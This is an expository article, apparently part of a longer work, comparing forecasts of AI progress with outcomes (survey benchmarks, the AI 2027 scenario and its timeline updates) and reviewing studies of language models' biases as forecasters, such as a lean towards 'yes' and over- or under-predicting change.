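The AI Digest surveyed 421 people, whose forecasts can be compared with the starting values and the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the figures below. Where OpenAI's o3 model had just set a new record, the table uses the higher starting value.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
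| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

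The median forecast was closer to the result than a no-change baseline on every measure except public concern. Forecasters expected slightly too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and far too little on Cybench. Some thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they could draw attention to their models' hacking abilities. Others expected the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate existing trends.

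Extrapolation would still have produced a revenue forecast that was too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The starting figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Tripling the corrected figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still well short of the result, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

The survey also included questions closer to Tetlock's format. OpenAI rated the risks from its models as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, although the forecasts averaged only 52%. If the forecasts were accurate and the outcomes independent, all three ratings would still rise about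 12% of the time, so this is too little evidence to establish a bias.

The respondents were also not a typical group of experts. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their underestimates of revenue and cybersecurity scores are striking partly because they expected such rapid progress. Respondents with later dates for human-level AI were about as accurate as those with earlier ones.

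AI may also have become good at forecasting sooner than people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI systems would beat a 2024 superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Parity falls short of winning, but 2030 and 2033 now look too late. The superforecasters were the specialists on this question, and specialists again expected the fastest change.

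### The AI Futures Project and the case for 2027

Some of the boldest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier read Tetlock's data as evidence that trend extrapolation beat all the human forecasters. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later, meaning that they put at least half of the probability on years after 2027.

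In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own group's predictions and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They later added a preliminary estimate of 75%, using data up to July 2026. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

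The total depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating the total. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75% in the original grading. By either method, *AI 2027* overpredicted change. But if the pace of progress was roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of what it predicted, the scenario was much closer to reality than a forecast of no progress would have been.

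The group's expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Automated coding here means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Forecasting AI progress is difficult partly because forecasters must choose a trend to extrapolate. The group's original model used the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation. People also disagree about whether the trend should accelerate, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously. The authors now prefer to extrapolate how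 much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term refers to AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

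Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Using an index that combines several benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so they conclude that AI has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

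If METR is right, some of the people who expected the fastest progress still underestimated it. But METR's estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the update. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence.

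Continuity is hard to define even after a forecaster decides to follow a trend. METR's index, for example, used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. Over two years, the no-change baseline implies no increase, the older trend implies 30 points and the recent trend implies 58. Most simple projections in the November update use recent trends and put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The forecast therefore requires a pace that is only about a year old to continue and gains on measurable tasks to carry over to research as a whole, but it does not require further acceleration.

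### Capability and economic effects

Fast progress on benchmarks does not show how quickly AI will change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will spread over decades because businesses and institutions take time to reorganize around it. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little benefit until their owners redesigned how the factories worked.

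Someone can accept that AI capabilities are progressing rapidly and still hold the slow-diffusion view. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean for real work. Lifland co-authored *AI 2027*, while Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, unlike a research project with millions of lines of code. Forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence against the slow-diffusion view.

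Revenue challenges Tetlock's finding more directly, since customers paid AI companies almost twice as much in 2025 as forecasters expected. But revenue does not measure how much more customers produce with the tools. The AI Futures Project cites a METR experiment in which open-source programmers took longer over tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. These were people's impressions in a different setting, and even a real doubling of coding speed would speed up research by less, because experiments also need computing power.

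This evidence cannot yet settle the long-range disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while domain experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a more recent expert panel put the risk of AI causing a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The tournament's short-range scores offer little help in judging such forecasts, because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and those on employment and on the software and information services share of the US economy should provide a better test of AI's economic effects than another set of benchmark scores.

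## AI systems as forecasters since 2024

AI forecasting systems are language models that give probabilities for future events, alone or with tools such as web search. The best are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters. It is much less clear whether they overpredict change, because most tests measure the size of their errors but not the direction.

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer tournament.

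People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Bots took the top two places that summer, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute reported similar results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

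Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI systems have caught up with its forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even if traders are overreacting to news. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecast about the Federal Reserve and were right. If traders often overreacted, such systems would overpredict change, but the evidence is one example from a competitor.

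### Why accuracy scores do not show direction

Suppose a change occurs in 30% of cases. One system always gives it a 40% chance and another always gives it 20%. The first overpredicts change and the second underpredicts it, each by ten points, yet both have a Brier score of 0.22 on the 0-to-1 scale. A system that always said 30% would score 0.21. Because a ten-point bias worsens the score by only 0.01, a system could rival superforecasters and still have that bias.

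To find the direction of the bias, researchers can subtract the frequency of change from the average forecast, which gives +10 points for one system and −10 for the other. They first have to reverse any question on which "yes" means no change. Otherwise, if half the questions are of that kind, a system that overpredicts change by ten points will be ten points too low on "yes" for that half and ten points too high for the rest, so its average error will be zero and the bias will be hidden.

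Most of the available studies measure a lean towards "yes" without coding which answers would be changes.

### The lean towards "yes"

Tetlock co-wrote one of the earliest of these studies, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 language models between October 2023 and January 2024. The models' average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the questions (45%) resolved "Yes". The researchers compared this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they read.

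The 12-point gap would have vanished if just four more questions had resolved "Yes". Even so, the median of the models' forecasts scored 0.20, far better than the 0.45 that always forecasting "No" would have scored on these questions.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar lean towards "Yes" in a much larger sample of 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The average forecast exceeded the frequency of "Yes" by 11.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Claude Sonnet and 14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, since the questions had already resolved. All three were nearly certain and correct on 27% of the questions. Knowing the answer reduces errors, so the lean may be larger on questions whose answers the models could not have known.

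Errors also had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. The signed average errors are better evidence of a shared bias, because errors can be correlated even when two models are biased in opposite directions. If one forecaster always says 20% and another always says 80%, their errors are perfectly correlated because both rise and fall with the same outcomes, even if the first forecaster is far too low on average and the second far too high.

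Spiro also compared the models with Metaculus's human forecasters, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The table shows how many points the average forecast was above or below the frequency of "Yes".

| Subject | Three models | Humans, before ChatGPT | Humans, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
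| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The human forecasts, weighted by the number of questions, were about seven points too high before ChatGPT and almost unbiased afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models picked up existing human biases from their training data. The resemblance between model and human biases is suggestive, but it rests on five subjects, and the pre-ChatGPT figure for technology comes from only 16 questions. Models and humans also answered many of the same questions, so an unusual run of "No" results would make both look biased.

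Many Metaculus questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and a "yes" to those questions often means change. The lean towards "yes" therefore probably includes some overprediction of change, but neither study shows how much. Both tested older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are a poor guide to the systems that now compete with superforecasters.

### Optimism and change

Newer models show a related pattern on questions that have no real outcome. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers calculated a score for each model:

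Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A positive score counts as optimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 to +16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

However, the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats success and failure identically. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, but so does a pessimistic model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. The score measures how much extra probability a model gives to whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave success an average of about 57% and failure about 56%, which looks more like the lean towards "yes" than optimism.

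An optimistic model would not necessarily overpredict change. It might overestimate the chance that an unprofitable startup will begin to make money, which is a change, but also the chance that a healthy person will stay healthy, which is the status quo.

In the experiment, the lean disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate, because the models repeated that figure. Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after developers trained them to act as chat assistants. That training raised the score in all four pairs of Llama models and lowered it in all five Qwen pairs. Because later training can strengthen or reverse the lean, human biases in the original training data can't fully explain it.

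### Predicting what households will do

Forecasts about people whose starting position is known provide better evidence on how models predict change. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on data from six surveys of American households. The models predicted each household's next answers from its recent history, so the researchers could compare the predictions with a no-change baseline.

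On tasks with a fixed list of answers, three frontier models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) predicted the most common outcome, usually the status quo, more often than it occurred. In one task, the models predicted that 94% to 100% of unemployed workers would still be unemployed a month later, but half were.

Taken together, the models' answers contain too little change, which matters to anyone using them to simulate an economy. This looks like the opposite of Tetlock's finding that experts overpredict change, but it does not show that the models' probabilities are wrong, because they had to choose one answer for each worker. If every worker has a 55% chance of staying unemployed, "still unemployed" is the best single guess every time. A model could make that guess for everyone and still give an accurate 55% when asked for a probability. Tetlock's rat did well in the maze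 the same way, by always choosing the likelier option.

On other tasks in the benchmark, the models erred in the opposite direction. In some, they had to predict the probabilities people would report in a survey, such as their expectations for inflation. About 27% of people repeated their previous answers exactly, and no model beat the no-change baseline on these tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models underestimating how persistent beliefs are.

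The models also overestimated how strongly people would react to policies and shocks. One question asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household said 5%, while the three frontier models predicted 30% to 40%. The models were still useful on numerical tasks overall, where Fable 5.1's error was about 12% smaller than the no-change baseline's. The direction of their errors depended on the task, so they were not consistently biased towards either change or the status quo.

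### How long models expect the present to last

Real data rarely reveal how much change a forecaster should have expected. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, avoided this problem by generating artificial time series with the equation

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here μ is a constant, which the researchers set to zero, and ε is a random shock. The persistence, ρ, is the share of the current value that carries over to the next period. If ρ is 0, past values don't help predict the next one, and if ρ is 1, the best forecast is no change. Each model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast later ones. The researchers then calculated the persistence that its forecasts implied.

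One step ahead, the large models' forecasts (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) implied roughly the true persistence. The smaller models' forecasts (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) implied too much persistence, especially when true persistence was low. Five steps ahead, the large models' forecasts also implied too much, as did those of human participants in the original experiment. Telling the large models the form of the equation made their one-step forecasts worse.

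After a shock, a model that overestimates persistence predicts too little change if the status quo is the latest value, but too much if it is the long-run average. Suppose a series has a long-run average of zero and a persistence of 0.4, and a shock has just pushed it to 50. The correct forecast for the next period is 20, but a model that estimates persistence at 0.8 forecasts 40. It predicts a fall of 10 from the latest value instead of 30, which leaves the series 40 above its long-run average instead of 20. Tetlock's example of the oil-price shock involves the same error.

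### Preferences and prompts

Some experiments test whether models prefer the status quo when they judge between options, not whether they expect it to continue. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, labeled one of two everyday options as the status quo and asked models how likely it was to be the better choice. The label had no confirmed effect. Of the earlier studies that Jhang cites, one found that models prefer change and another found that they prefer the status quo.

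Forecasting bots can also favour the status quo because their makers tell them to. In its analysis of a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus published the prompt its own bots used for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus told the bots to identify the status quo outcome and describe one scenario that leads to "No" and one that leads to "Yes". It also told them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

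That instruction is close to Tetlock's advice. It should help a model that overpredicts change, but it could make an unbiased model underpredict it. Suppose change occurs in 20% of cases and the instruction lowers every forecast by a third. A model that averaged 30% without the instruction would then average 20%, which is correct, but a model that already averaged 20% would drop to about 13%.

The tournament results cannot show which of these happened, because Metaculus ran 42 bots with the same prompt and no matching set without the instruction. The bot using OpenAI's o3 model came second out of 96 entrants. The closest evidence comes from Cho and Koshiyama, who warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46%. This suggests an instruction can move forecasts by a few percentage points, though theirs was about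 optimism and the scenarios were invented.

A lean towards "no" is hard to notice because 80% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's 2025 tournament resolved "No". Always giving "yes" a probability of zero would have earned a Brier score of 0.20 on these questions, and always giving it 20% would have earned 0.16. Metaculus scored the bots relative to other forecasters and did not compare them with either rule. It also did not report the bots' average forecast, which would have shown whether they leaned towards "yes" or "no".

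One bot's maker said that "positive bias" had been a major problem in the previous tournament, so they withheld every forecast above 50%. This backfired because rival bots earned points by answering those questions correctly. Another maker reported that models tended to forecast in steps of five or ten points even when asked for more precision. Rounding a 3% chance up to 5% overpredicts a rare change, much as the ten-point scale could in Tetlock's study.

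Metaculus could test its instruction about the status quo by running the same model with and without it on the same questions, coded so that "yes" means change. The test would need many questions where change was likely, because a bot that favours the status quo too much scores only slightly worse when most things stay the same.
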